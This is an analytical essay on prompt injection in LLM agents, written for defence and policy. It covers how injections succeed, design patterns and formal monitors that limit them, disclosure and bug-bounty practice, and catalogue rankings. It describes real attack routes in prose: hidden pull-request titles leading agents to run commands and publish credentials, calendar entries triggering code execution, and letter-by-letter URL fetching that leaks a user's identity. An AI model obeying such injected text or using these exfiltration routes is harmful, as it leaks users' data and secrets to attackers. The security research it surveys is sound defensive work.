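Google DeepMind, for example, tested Gemini with a method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning, which generates hostile texts, tries them on the model, discards the failures and develops the promising ones. SecurityWeek reports that in an email scenario, the method succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and still succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5. The method writes new texts for each target, so Gemini 2.5 can't have improved merely by memorising old ones.

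A model that did well on one set of attacks can also do worse when new wordings are added. In July 2026, attacks on Gray Swan's benchmark succeeded against Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time. In September, after the reported benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, the rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also started counting answers from the older fallback model, but found that this didn't raise the rate for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1, so the added scenarios and attacks are the most likely explanation for the increase.

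The third premise, that blocking one wording leaves the cause in place, holds for filters and narrow patches. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) recounts how adaptive testing, in which attackers revise their texts in response to a defence, has overturned published claims about a dozen defences.

A patch can block a route that attacks depend on, rather than a particular wording. When Microsoft removed embedded images from outside content that reached Copilot, the change worked against every text that needed such an image, in any language or cipher. It removed one consequence of prompt injection but not the cause. Only patches aimed at wordings are futile, though people who argue for managing prompt injection as a class sometimes talk as if all patches were.

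### What permissions limit

An attacker's wording affects how likely an injection is to succeed and which of the available harms it causes. The product's permissions set the worst that can happen:

expected loss per attack ≤ Pr[success] × worst loss the permissions allow

Suppose one injection in 1,000 succeeds against an agent that pays invoices. If the agent can pay up to £50,000 without approval, the expected loss is at most £50 per attack. Lowering the limit to £50 reduces that maximum to five pence. The developer knows that the lower limit cuts the maximum by a factor of 1,000. A better-trained model might cut the probability of a successful injection by the same factor, but the developer could confirm that only for attacks somebody had tried.

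David C quotes a rule for setting permissions that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from somebody, the model's privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger has no right to search a user's mailbox, so an assistant that has just read a stranger's email shouldn't be able to search the mailbox either.

The rule is sound, but it prevents useful work. An assistant that reads a customer's complaint could no longer look up the customer's order in the company's internal system, which may be why the company bought the assistant. Most of the difficulty in securing agents comes from this conflict between security and usefulness, because an agent often needs outside text to choose its next step.

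The fourth premise also requires a broad definition of "permissions". The scam message in Google Docs, for example, needed no access to anything. When a product can only write text, harm is limited by what readers are willing to do in response.

### Designs that offer guarantees

The most serious challenge to the argument comes from people who accept that the model will sometimes obey hostile text and design the rest of the system so that it doesn't matter. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from one principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to build agents on this principle:

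- *Action selector.* The model translates a request into one of a fixed set of actions, such as sending a customer the link to their last order, and never sees what the action returns. Hostile text in the result can't reach the model, but the product can do nothing that isn't on the list.
- *Plan then execute.* The agent fixes its tool calls before it reads any outside material. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the body of the email.
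- *Map-reduce.* A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns something narrow, such as "yes" or "no" to whether the file is an invoice. Other software combines the answers. A hostile document can get itself wrongly classified but can't affect how the system treats the others.
- *Dual LLM.* One model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text. A second model reads the outside text and has no tools. Its answer goes into a labelled container, which the first model can pass to a tool without looking inside.
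- *Code then execute.* The model writes a complete program for the task, and the program sends any outside text to models without tools. As in a fixed plan, an injection can still corrupt the content that the program handles.
- *Context minimisation.* The system deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose. A customer's request for a car quote becomes a database query, and the request is gone before the model writes its reply, so it can't demand a discount. This pattern helps against direct injection, which several of the others leave open.

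Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications, including résumé screening, which they match with the map-reduce and dual LLM patterns. In David C's example, a separate model could read each CV and return only a score. A hidden line in one CV could then not lower a rival's score or make the tool send an email. It could still raise that candidate's own score, so the candidate with the white text might still get the interview.

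CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known code-then-execute system. A model that sees only the user's request writes the program. As the program runs, the system tracks where each piece of data came from, which gives each tool call a record of whose text influenced it. Ordinary tool calls lack this record. The system checks it against a policy before allowing the call. For example, a policy could forbid sending bank details to an email address that came from a stranger's document.

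The protection makes the system considerably less useful. Garby (2026) reports in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves its utility on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Chang and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped nearly all of their rewritten attacks but left most of the users' tasks unfinished.

Future defenses may reduce agents' performance less. Garby built a programming language for agents in which every value carries a label for its source, and used a computer to check proofs about the software that runs the language. An agent written in this language performed about as well on the banking tasks as CaMeL did without its policy checks. It resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks, which is impressive, but those two succeeded even though the underlying software had proved security properties.

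### What a proof covers

Dongol describes precisely what a guarantee of this kind covers. In one example, Alice asks an agent to summarise an email. The agent looks up her account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, so the attacker gets the number if the agent has a tool for fetching pages.

A monitor, ordinary software that every tool call must pass through, can disable the fetching tool as soon as the agent reads untrusted text. The model may still generate the hostile call, but the monitor blocks it.

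Dongol compares such an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if it leaks only what the reference agent would leak. A calendar assistant that sends Alice's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting passes this test even if an injection triggers the message, because an honest request would have produced it too. The assistant fails if an injection gets it to add a password reset code to the message.

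The main theorem is that an agent with a fixed plan is relatively secure if, no later than the first untrusted read, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. This holds whichever texts the model treats as instructions. A computer checked the proof, which is far better evidence than a benchmark score. The theorem assumes that each injection is a single tool call, that when the model obeys an injection doesn't depend on the secrets, and that the attacker sees messages but not their exact timing.

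If the agent reads the email before the monitor withdraws the tool, an injected call can run in between. Human approval has a similar weakness. Suppose Alice approves "send a reply" and the monitor then permits one outgoing message. An injection can use that permission to send her private data instead of her reply. Asking Alice to approve the exact text prevents this, though an attacker who can time the messages may still learn whether the private data matched her reply.

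Relative security doesn't measure usefulness. A monitor that refuses every call passes the test trivially, and a task that requires a reply to the email fails if the monitor has withdrawn the sending tool.

The proof also leaves out much of what commercial products do. It covers leaks but not other damage an attack can make an agent do, such as deleting files. It excludes poisoned tool descriptions, groups of agents, and tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. Above all, it excludes agents in which the model chooses each tool call as it goes, because they have no fixed plan to check against. Most general-purpose agents work this way. A coding agent, for example, has to read the bug report before it can choose which file to edit.

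Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the same distinction. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as the agents and their defences depend on the current kind of language model. The design patterns they propose protect against prompt injection by making agents less general.

The objection therefore holds for narrow products. A customer service tool that can only pick from a list of harmless links has a very small residual risk, and its owner can explain why without citing any success rate. Nobody has offered a comparable guarantee for an agent that reads whatever it finds and decides what to do next.

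### No fix so far, or no fix possible

Sources differ in how strongly they claim that prompt injection may never be solved. David C writes that there is "a good chance" that nobody will ever mitigate it as fully as SQL injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Google makes no forecast but presents its defence of Gemini in Workspace, its office software, as continuous improvement against new attacks. Slashdot's *A Fundamental Flaw Leaves LLMs Strikingly Vulnerable To Attack* summarises a firmer claim that came out of Ye and colleagues' research on roles, that no amount of training will fully solve the problem because roles are fundamental to how these models work. In July 2026, Schneier on Security went further and called prevention "impossible in the general case".

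A reader of the blog objected that the paper it cited was about jailbreaks, and that a model needn't process all its input as one undifferentiated stream. Formal results published in 2026 suggest the objection had some merit.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove an impossibility for models that convert trusted and untrusted words into numbers in the same way, as today's models do. Part of the proof concerns how well anyone could work out, from the numbers inside the model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate is

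½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text produce the same distribution of internal states and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. From this and two further steps, Pant and colleagues conclude that no defence that works purely inside such a model can guarantee perfect protection.

The argument depends heavily on the word "perfect". With a TV of 0.998 the error is 0.1%, and with a higher TV it could be one in a billion, which would satisfy almost any customer. The overlap is also only partly proved. A common word such as "the" certainly starts out as the same numbers in a system prompt and in an email, but Pant and colleagues assume that the overlap persists in the later stages, after the model has incorporated the surrounding text. That assumption seems plausible given how many attacks still work, but a sceptic would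 contest it.

The property they prove unattainable is also not quite the same as resistance to prompt injection. It requires that a model's decisions, such as whether to call a tool, never change when an attacker rewrites the same content in another form. A model would meet this requirement if it obeyed every injection in every form, and would violate it if it occasionally refused a harmless request because of its spelling.

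*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers only defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. No such defence can make every output safe if it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways and leaves safe prompts unchanged. Safe prompts can be arbitrarily close to the boundary between safe and unsafe prompts. Because the defence leaves all of them unchanged, it must also leave a prompt on the boundary unchanged. The proof doesn't cover systems that can reject a prompt, as many commercial filters do.

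Both results still allow some defenses. Pant and colleagues name three: separate processing for trusted and untrusted text, hard limits on which text can influence the model's decisions, and an external mechanism that decides on tool calls. CaMeL and Dongol's monitor already use the third. The first two would require changing the model, which researchers have begun to try. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports that a model becomes more robust with learned gates on its attention, the mechanism by which one part of a text influences another. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest marking regions of the context by type and using blocks of data that can't act as instructions. They think the difficulty is making such labels "semantically effective rather than merely decorative".

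There is good evidence that no fix inside the model exists yet, but not that one is impossible. Schneier predicted in 2024 that someone will eventually separate the data and control paths. The lack of a current fix is still enough reason to treat prompt injection as a class of risk, because a company choosing an email assistant today has to plan for the models it can buy.

With this weaker claim, the policy depends on the product and can change. The owner of a narrow tool can remove most of the risk now through design. The owner of a general-purpose agent should limit its permissions, fix specific bugs as they appear, and decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. That owner could reasonably restore some permissions if a new kind of model withstands adaptive attackers for long enough, or comes with a proof that covers agents without a fixed plan.

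## What researchers and vendors do with a new example

A researcher who finds a new way to make an email assistant leak mail has to decide whom to tell first. The security industry has a settled procedure for reporting specific bugs, but it works poorly when the finding is one more instance of a risk that nobody can remove. Researchers and vendors disagree about what to do in those cases.

### Report, fix, publish

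Researchers and vendors handle a new example through *coordinated disclosure*. The researcher reports the flaw privately, the vendor fixes it, and then one or both of them publish the details. The delay keeps the flaw from attackers while customers are still exposed, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to fix it quickly.

AI companies ask for the same treatment, usually through a *bug bounty*, a programme that pays outsiders for reports. In its May 2026 policy, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until the company gives written permission. Google pays only if it has had time to fix the problem before publication, but it doesn't try to control what researchers publish after that. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) uses the slogan "we buy bugs, not silence"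 to explain this policy.

Some prompt injections go through this procedure smoothly. Oasis Security's *Claudy Day* describes three flaws in Anthropic's chat service that together let an attacker reach a chosen victim, add hidden instructions to the victim's prompt and take data from past conversations. Oasis told Anthropic before publishing, and Anthropic fixed the injection. Anthropic had a specific flaw to fix, because the website was submitting text that its chat box didn't display.

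There is no patch for a model's tendency to obey hostile text. Preamble reported it privately to OpenAI in May 2022, and language models still have it today. If no fix is coming, a researcher who reports an attack privately must either stay silent indefinitely or publish while the attack still works.

### Bargury's case for open sharing

In an April 2025 essay titled *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the AI security company Zenity, argued that researchers should stop treating each successful injection as a secret.

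Bargury assumes that vendors can't fix prompt injection. If a vendor blocks one prompt, another turns up, often on the same day. Announcing a "fix" therefore does harm, because customers believe the danger has passed when an attacker can still make the agent do anything it can do for them. An agent's exposure depends on how much risk the vendor accepted to make it more powerful. Customers can't judge that trade-off without vivid examples of what can go wrong, and private reporting keeps those examples from them.

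Bargury would handle injections like malware. Malicious programs are an inherent risk of any computer that can run arbitrary software, so nobody reports each new one privately to Microsoft or Apple and waits for a patch. Security companies share new malware as soon as possible through services such as VirusTotal, which pools information about suspicious files. Bargury would reserve private disclosure for mistakes in an agent's architecture, since a vendor can make a risky design choice without realising it.

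Training has made models considerably harder to hijack, so the premise is too strong as stated. But the argument still holds as long as vendors can only make attacks less frequent, because their customers then have to decide how much access to give the agent and need evidence to do so.

### Where the comparison with malware breaks down

Bargury acknowledges that security companies often share a *hash* of a malware file, a short fingerprint computed from it. Anyone with the hash can recognise the file, but nobody can rebuild the file from it, so publishing the hash gives attackers nothing. The hash of a hostile email would be equally safe to publish but nearly useless, because it would match only one of the many possible wordings. Malware authors also alter their files to escape detection, but rewording an email takes no programming. To help anyone, the researcher would have to share the text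 of the email, which attackers could reuse.

Shared injection texts could help developers train and test their models, though a bigger collection isn't always better. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and that a large collection may hide repeats of the same attack. Someone would need to sort a public pool of injections by how they are constructed before its size meant much.

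A saved injection is also less likely to keep working than a saved malware sample. According to Brown and Jaycox, Google's staff sometimes couldn't reproduce an attack even when the report was well written and came with a clear video. Closely related models respond differently to the same text, and further training can make a problem disappear and come back. When an attempt failed, the staff couldn't tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked only about once in a hundred tries.

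The most common objection to open sharing is that attackers can use a published example before defenders can respond. A company can load a new malware hash into its antivirus software within hours. A company that rents an AI assistant usually can't change the vendor's filters, so it has to switch off a feature or wait. The cost of publishing depends on two quantities:

expected victims = successful attacks per day × days of exposure

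Suppose a secret flaw harms one user a day and a vendor under no pressure takes 90 days to fix it, for a total of 90 victims. If publication multiplies the attacks by ten but makes the vendor fix the flaw within five days, the total is 50. If the vendor has no fix and users can't protect themselves, publication leads to 900 victims over the same 90 days. These figures are invented, but they show that the objection to publication is strongest when neither vendors nor users can act on the news.

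The Slack AI case supports publishing new examples. Slack had defended its assistant's behaviour in private, then deployed a patch on the day PromptArmor published. But some vendors don't act on the warning that publication gives them. Superhuman's email assistant had a vulnerability similar to EchoLeak months after EchoLeak became public.

It also matters which part of an attack the researcher publishes. A new wording probably adds little to what attackers have, if Bargury is right that another appears within a day. A new exit for stolen data would help them much more. An attacker who learned about EchoLeak's Teams relay before Microsoft closed it would have skipped the hardest step. Under Bargury's rule, the researcher would keep the relay private, because it is a flaw in the architecture, but could share the wording. That seems right, but a working demonstration usually contains both,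 so the researcher has to separate them before sharing any of it.

### What the bounties pay for

Vendors that run bug bounties have to make a similar distinction when they say which reports they will pay for. Google's programme for generative AI received more than 140 reports in its first year. About one in six led to a change in a product, and Google paid out a little over $50,000.

Brown and Jaycox give three reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. A jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session. Deciding whether two jailbreaks are the same is hard, which matters when only the first person to report a bug gets paid. And there may be infinitely many jailbreaks, so fixing them all may be infeasible. The last two reasons also apply to the different wordings of an indirect injection, but the first doesn't, because an indirect injection harms someone other than the attacker.

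Google follows this logic in its current rules, introduced in October 2025 for a separate AI programme. The programme excludes direct prompt injection and jailbreaks but pays for reports of their consequences. According to SecurityWeek, the highest awards are $20,000 for an attack that changes a victim's account or data in a flagship product and $15,000 for the theft of sensitive data. Money attracts such reports. At an invitation-only event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 AI reports and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*.

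Other vendors' rules are broadly similar but differ in their conditions. The table summarises the rules OpenAI (2026) announced in March, Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot and Anthropic's May policy.

| Programme | Accepts | Normally excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI products | Changes to a victim's account or data, theft of sensitive data | Direct injection, jailbreaks |
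| OpenAI, safety bounty | Injection by a third party that makes an agent leak data or do harm at least 50% of the time | Jailbreaks |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Flaws with a demonstrable effect on customers' security | Injection that affects only the attacker, leaks of the system prompt |
| GitHub, Copilot | Injection that exposes another repository's data, bypasses a permission or skips a required confirmation | Influence on Copilot's output alone |
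| Anthropic, products and infrastructure | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful content, hallucinations |

OpenAI's safety bounty avoids the argument over definitions by accepting reports that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Its 50% success-rate threshold is harder to defend. An attack that works one time in five falls below it, yet someone who sends that attack to 1,000 users can expect about 200 victims. OpenAI's staff need to be able to reproduce a reported attack, but ten successes in 50 attempts would show that the flaw is real.

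Microsoft pays between $250 and $30,000 for flaws in Copilot. It typically doesn't pay for flaws "already known to the wider security community", or for patterns for which it is investigating broad mitigations. Read literally, either exclusion could rule out almost any new use of a familiar pathway. But Microsoft judges submissions case by case, and its 2025 live hacking event offered a bonus for prompt injection, so in practice it doesn't reject all such submissions.

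Anthropic pays one bounty for several vulnerabilities with the same underlying cause. This is a normal rule for software, where one faulty function may cause ten symptoms. But if every prompt injection shares a cause, the rule could in theory allow only one bounty for the whole class. A separate Anthropic programme pays up to $35,000 for a "universal" jailbreak, a technique that gets detailed answers to a wide range of dangerous biological questions. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks Anthropic has already resolved, according to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*. Bargury proposes the opposite, but secrecy is easier to justify for biological weapons, because a published jailbreak could help someone harm people who never chose to use the product.

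0din, a programme run by Mozilla, also pays for reports about other companies' AI products, including those from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Like Google, it bases payments on the harm an attack could do. It offers $2,500 to $7,500 for a report showing that an attacker can make an application alter data, and $5,000 to $15,000 for one showing that an attacker can make it run commands.

Vendors have a practical reason to keep their rules narrow, because AI has made plausible but false reports easy to write. Google stopped accepting reports on its open-source products after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). A programme that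 paid for every sentence that could sway a chatbot would get far more reports than its staff could read.

### Comment and Control

A case from 2026 shows what can happen when researchers report an attack to vendors who consider the problem known. Aonan Guan, a security engineer, worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on "Comment and Control", an attack that affected Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. All three products can run on GitHub Actions, a service that carries out automated jobs on a project's code.

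The entry points were titles, comments and bug reports that an outsider can write. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Comments* describes how the title of a pull request led Anthropic's tool to run commands, collect credentials and publish them as if they were a security finding. Google's tool revealed its own API key. For Copilot, the researchers hid the text in a comment that GitHub doesn't display. The stolen data left through GitHub itself, as in the later Azure DevOps case. The attacks on the Anthropic and Google tools could start without the victim doing anything, but somebody had to assign the hostile issue to Copilot.

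Guan holds that the injection in these attacks "is not a bug", because the agent is supposed to read the hostile text. The researchers still followed the usual order, telling each vendor privately, waiting, and then publishing an account that named all three products. Disclosing the attacks this way is consistent with Bargury's distinction, since Guan mainly objects to the architecture, which gave the agents powerful tools and secret keys in the same environment where they processed strangers' text.

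All three vendors confirmed the findings and paid, but not much:

- Anthropic received the report in October 2025 and asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens. When it learned that it could, it raised the severity from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 and paid $100. It blocked one of the tool's commands and expanded the security advice in its documentation.
- Google paid $1,337 and added warnings to the system prompt.
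- GitHub at first called the report a known issue that it couldn't reproduce. In March it paid $500, said the work had "sparked some great internal discussions" and classed the problem as a known architectural limitation.

Guan told SecurityWeek that the attack on Anthropic's tool should still work in principle with different text, but had not tried a full bypass after the change. Google's agent still had the same tools after Google added its warnings.

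The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE number. Developers often set their automated jobs to use one version of a tool so that an update can't break them. Security scanners check the versions a company uses against the public list of CVEs, so they don't flag a flaw that has no entry, and a developer on an old version may never hear about it.

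The Next Web attributes the silence partly to the lack of an established framework for disclosing flaws in AI agents. That explanation has some merit, but vendors have disclosed flaws without one. Amazon and GitLab have filed CVEs for flaws that involve prompt injection, and Anthropic's Git MCP server has three CVEs.

GitHub's reply describes language models accurately but is a poor description of what Guan reported. GitHub can't guarantee that a model will ignore a hidden comment, but a vendor can decide which keys the agent can read while it processes one. For Anthropic's tool, Guan suggested granting access only to the tools that a security review needs. That would limit the damage however the attacker words the injection, whereas if a vendor blocks a single command, the attacker can look for another.

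### "Outside our current threat model"

Anthropic refused more firmly in February 2026. The security company LayerX had examined Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Claude to programs on the user's computer. In LayerX's example, a user asks Claude to check the latest calendar events and "take care of it". One event contains hostile instructions, which Claude passes to another extension that can run code.

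In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, LayerX scores the flaw 10 out of 10 and objects that the extensions run with full access to the computer. Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*.

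Every product needs a *threat model*, a statement of which attackers and attacks it should withstand. Anthropic can fairly point out that the victim must have installed an extension that runs code and then given Claude a very open-ended request. These conditions make the maximum score look too high. But a user who asks Claude to deal with a calendar hasn't agreed to run a stranger's program, and many people wouldn't guess that the two extensions could combine this way. If the vendor leaves this attack out of its threat model, users have to guard against it themselves.

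How a vendor first classifies a report can decide whether anyone acts on it. Rehberger, under the name Wunderwuzzi, showed that an injection could make Claude upload a user's private data to the attacker's own Anthropic account, up to 30 MB per file. Anthropic initially classed this as a "model safety issue" and not a security vulnerability, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*, and advised users to watch Claude and stop it if it did something unexpected. It later accepted that such leaks are within the scope of its bug bounty.

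Anthropic has also blocked an attack route by restricting what a tool can do. In July 2026, Willison described an attack on Claude's tool for fetching web pages. A hostile site carried instructions for Claude to find the user's profile by following links one letter at a time, so the sequence of pages it requested spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links found on a fetched page, which closed that path for leaking data, though the model may be as susceptible to injected instructions as before. Anthropic paid no bounty, saying it had already found the problem internally.

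### What a vendor still owes its users

If prompt injection is a class of risk, a vendor owes its users more information than the maker of an ordinary program would, because the users bear whatever risk remains after the vendor's fixes. The vendor doesn't have to eliminate the risk or announce every new wording of an attack.

A useful advisory on Guan's report would have named the affected versions and said that anyone able to write a title or comment the agent reads could start the attack. It would have listed the secrets the agent could access and told users how to remove them. It would also have advised users to replace any key that might already have leaked, which is necessary whether the cause was a bug or a limitation. None of this requires publishing the attack text. One advisory for each pathway would be enough, so security teams wouldn't receive a new notice for every rewording.

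A paragraph in the documentation is a weak substitute, since it mostly reaches people who are setting up the product. Vendors also differ in how they reward reports that lead to one. Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to describe a risk in its documentation. For its February 2026 event on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft said that flaws it handles through documentation alone typically earn nothing.

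Vendors often reply that users share the responsibility. Anthropic's *How we approach security* makes users of its coding agent responsible for reviewing proposed commands before approving them. GitHub takes a similar position on changes that a person accepts. This is reasonable when a developer is present and can see what the agent is about to do. It doesn't cover Guan's attacks on the Anthropic and Google tools, which ran automatically with nobody to approve the actions. A vendor that relies on human review has to make sure that the review happens and that the reviewer can see the text that prompted the action.

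Even a frank warning does customers little good if they can't stop an assistant from reading outside email without cancelling the whole product. They need to be able to turn off each entry point and permission separately, and to be told before the vendor adds a new one.

A vendor can be justified in delaying an advisory about an unfixed flaw while it closes a specific path for data to leave the product, because publishing sooner could help attackers. That is a weak reason for never disclosing a "known limitation", because if attackers already know about it, silence only keeps the information from customers.

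## What the catalogues list and how they rank

A customer whose vendor publishes no advisory can still look up the type of attack in a *catalogue*, a public list of attack types, weaknesses or incidents that an organisation keeps up to date. Three of the best known are OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, MITRE's ATLAS and NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. All three cover prompt injection, but their entries represent different things.

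### What one entry stands for

Each OWASP entry is a category of risk. An entry can name a cause, such as prompt injection (LLM01), a kind of harm, such as sensitive information disclosure, or a design mistake, such as excessive agency (giving a model more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires). A single attack therefore often fits several entries. OWASP (2026) writes for developers and security managers, so it also provides example scenarios and countermeasures.

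An ATLAS entry is a technique, meaning something an attacker does. PromptRiskDB's *LLM Prompt Injection* reproduces the ATLAS entry AML.T0051, which describes prompt injection as a possible first foothold for further steps in an attack. The entry lists direct, indirect and "triggered" injection. The last takes effect when a user does something or an event occurs in the system. ATLAS links its techniques to case studies and rates this one "realized", meaning that attackers have used it in real incidents. The entry's definition also includes attempts by users who only want harmful content from a model, which many researchers would call jailbreaking.

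NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks by what the attacker wants and can control. For generative AI, the 2025 edition lists four objectives: disrupting the service, corrupting its output, obtaining private information, and getting the system to help with misuse. The attacker's capabilities include control of training data, the ability to query the model, and control of outside resources that the model reads. Indirect injection requires control of such a resource, for example a web page, and can serve several of the objectives. Prompt injection therefore appears in several places in NIST's scheme but has a single entry in OWASP's list.

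### One attack in three catalogues

PromptRiskDB includes a case study from June 2025 in which researchers from Zenity attacked a customer service agent they had built in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, following the design of an agent at the consulting firm McKinsey. When a customer's email arrives, the agent looks up the customer's history, picks a suitable consultant and emails that consultant the request with the relevant background.

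The researchers first had to identify an inbox that an AI agent managed. They used injections to learn which knowledge sources and tools the agent had, then wrote a prompt that made it retrieve private data from the company's documents and customer database and email it out. Microsoft quickly fixed the problem and those prompts no longer work, though others might.

This attack fits at least four entries in OWASP's 2026 list. The hostile email is prompt injection. Discovering the agent's tools is hidden context exposure, which covers system prompts, tool descriptions and other material that users aren't supposed to see. SC Media reports that OWASP advises assuming people can discover such material and keeping passwords out of it. The agent's ability to email customer records to a stranger is excessive agency, and the leak is sensitive information disclosure.

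The four entries suggest practical remedies. This agent only needs to write to the firm's own consultants, so a limit on recipients would have kept it from sending data to outsiders. But a list of categories doesn't show the order of events, and here the researchers learned about the tools before they stole anything.

ATLAS does preserve the order. It also classes the case as an exercise, not a criminal attack. The case study gives no success rate and doesn't explain what Microsoft changed. PromptRiskDB describes four countermeasures for the technique, none of which reduces what the agent can reach: logging, guardrails against harmful input, guidelines that tell the model to refuse unsafe requests, and training that makes the model safer.

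In NIST's scheme, the attacker's objective is clearly to obtain private information, but the capability is debatable. If the customer's email counts as outside material, the attacker controls a resource and the injection is indirect. But the agent's purpose is to act on customers' requests, so an analyst could also treat the email as a query and the injection as direct. It is useful to raise this question early because the developer has to decide how much authority a customer's email should have. NIST's scheme doesn't record the steps of the attack or Microsoft's response, because it classifies attacks rather than documenting incidents.

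An appendix to OWASP's 2026 list maps the ten risks to nine other schemes, including ATLAS and CWE, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The nine include two NIST documents but not NIST AI 100-2.

### OWASP's separate list for agents

In December 2025 OWASP published a Top 10 for Agentic Applications. Invicti explains that the LLM list covers a model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. Speakeasy's *The OWASP Agentic Top 10, explained* describes the LLM list as modelling a single interaction, in which the model receives a prompt and the application uses the text it returns.

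The top entry for agents, ASI01, is *agent goal hijack*. Aikido, a security company, summarises it as an attacker changing an agent's objectives or decisions through malicious text, for example in an email, a PDF or a meeting invitation. This is essentially prompt injection described by its effect on an agent, but prompt injection is the broader category. A hidden line in a CV that raises the candidate's score is an injection even if the recruiting tool can only return a score and so isn't an agent.

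Other entries on the agentic list describe how an injection travels or what it does next. The attack in which ChatGPT saved a hostile instruction belongs under ASI06, memory and context poisoning. The one in which GitHub Copilot ran a program belongs under ASI05, unexpected code execution. ASI02 covers misuse of tools, and ASI07 covers insecure communication between agents. Anyone who counted only goal hijacks would miss attacks that began with injected text but were filed under these other headings.

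The boundary between the two lists is hard to apply. Bhavsar, Branconier and Lacey's *OWASP ASI01* opens its account of goal hijack with EchoLeak. In that attack, Copilot searched the employee's material but used no tool to send anything out, so EchoLeak could reasonably go on either list.

Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* recommends asking whether each AI component can call tools, whether it carries information between sessions, and what it can write to. The answers indicate which list applies. They also show how much damage an injection could do, so they are useful even when it is unclear which list to use.

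### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

OWASP based its earlier rankings on the judgement of practitioners. For the 2026 edition, published in early August, it also used records of things that had gone wrong. According to ReversingLabs, which quotes the list's founder, Steve Wilson, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to read them, and 6,639 records (86%) had enough detail to sort.

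The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the result and the incident data for one quarter. The project leaders gave the vote more weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, which one noisy year of data could override. The incident data could still move an entry by a tier if it differed widely from the vote.

| 2026 | Risk | 2025 | What stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
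| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | Vote and incidents agree closely |
| 3 | Excessive agency | 6 | Vote and incidents agree closely |
| 4 | Supply chain | 3 | Covers third-party models, data and software |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | 4 | Now includes malicious fine-tuning |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | 10 | Largest rise; now emphasises requests that cost the victim far more than the attacker |
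| 7 | Misinformation | 9 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | 7 | Previously limited to leaks of the system prompt |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | Concerns the search systems that supply documents to a model |
| 10 | Improper output handling | 5 | Largest fall, despite a wider scope |

A risk that falls in the table hasn't necessarily shrunk. Improper output handling fell, but its entry now explicitly includes programs that automatically load images and other outside content named in a model's answer. EchoLeak and many other attacks used this automatic loading to get data out. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, calls the entry's fall "a relative move on a crowded list".

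The incident data must have included more than ten categories, since prompt injection could otherwise not have fallen outside the top ten. This gives a rough upper limit on its count. If each incident went into one category, at least ten categories had as many incidents as prompt injection or more. Prompt injection then accounted for no more than

6,639 ÷ 11 ≈ 603 incidents

or about 9% of those sorted.

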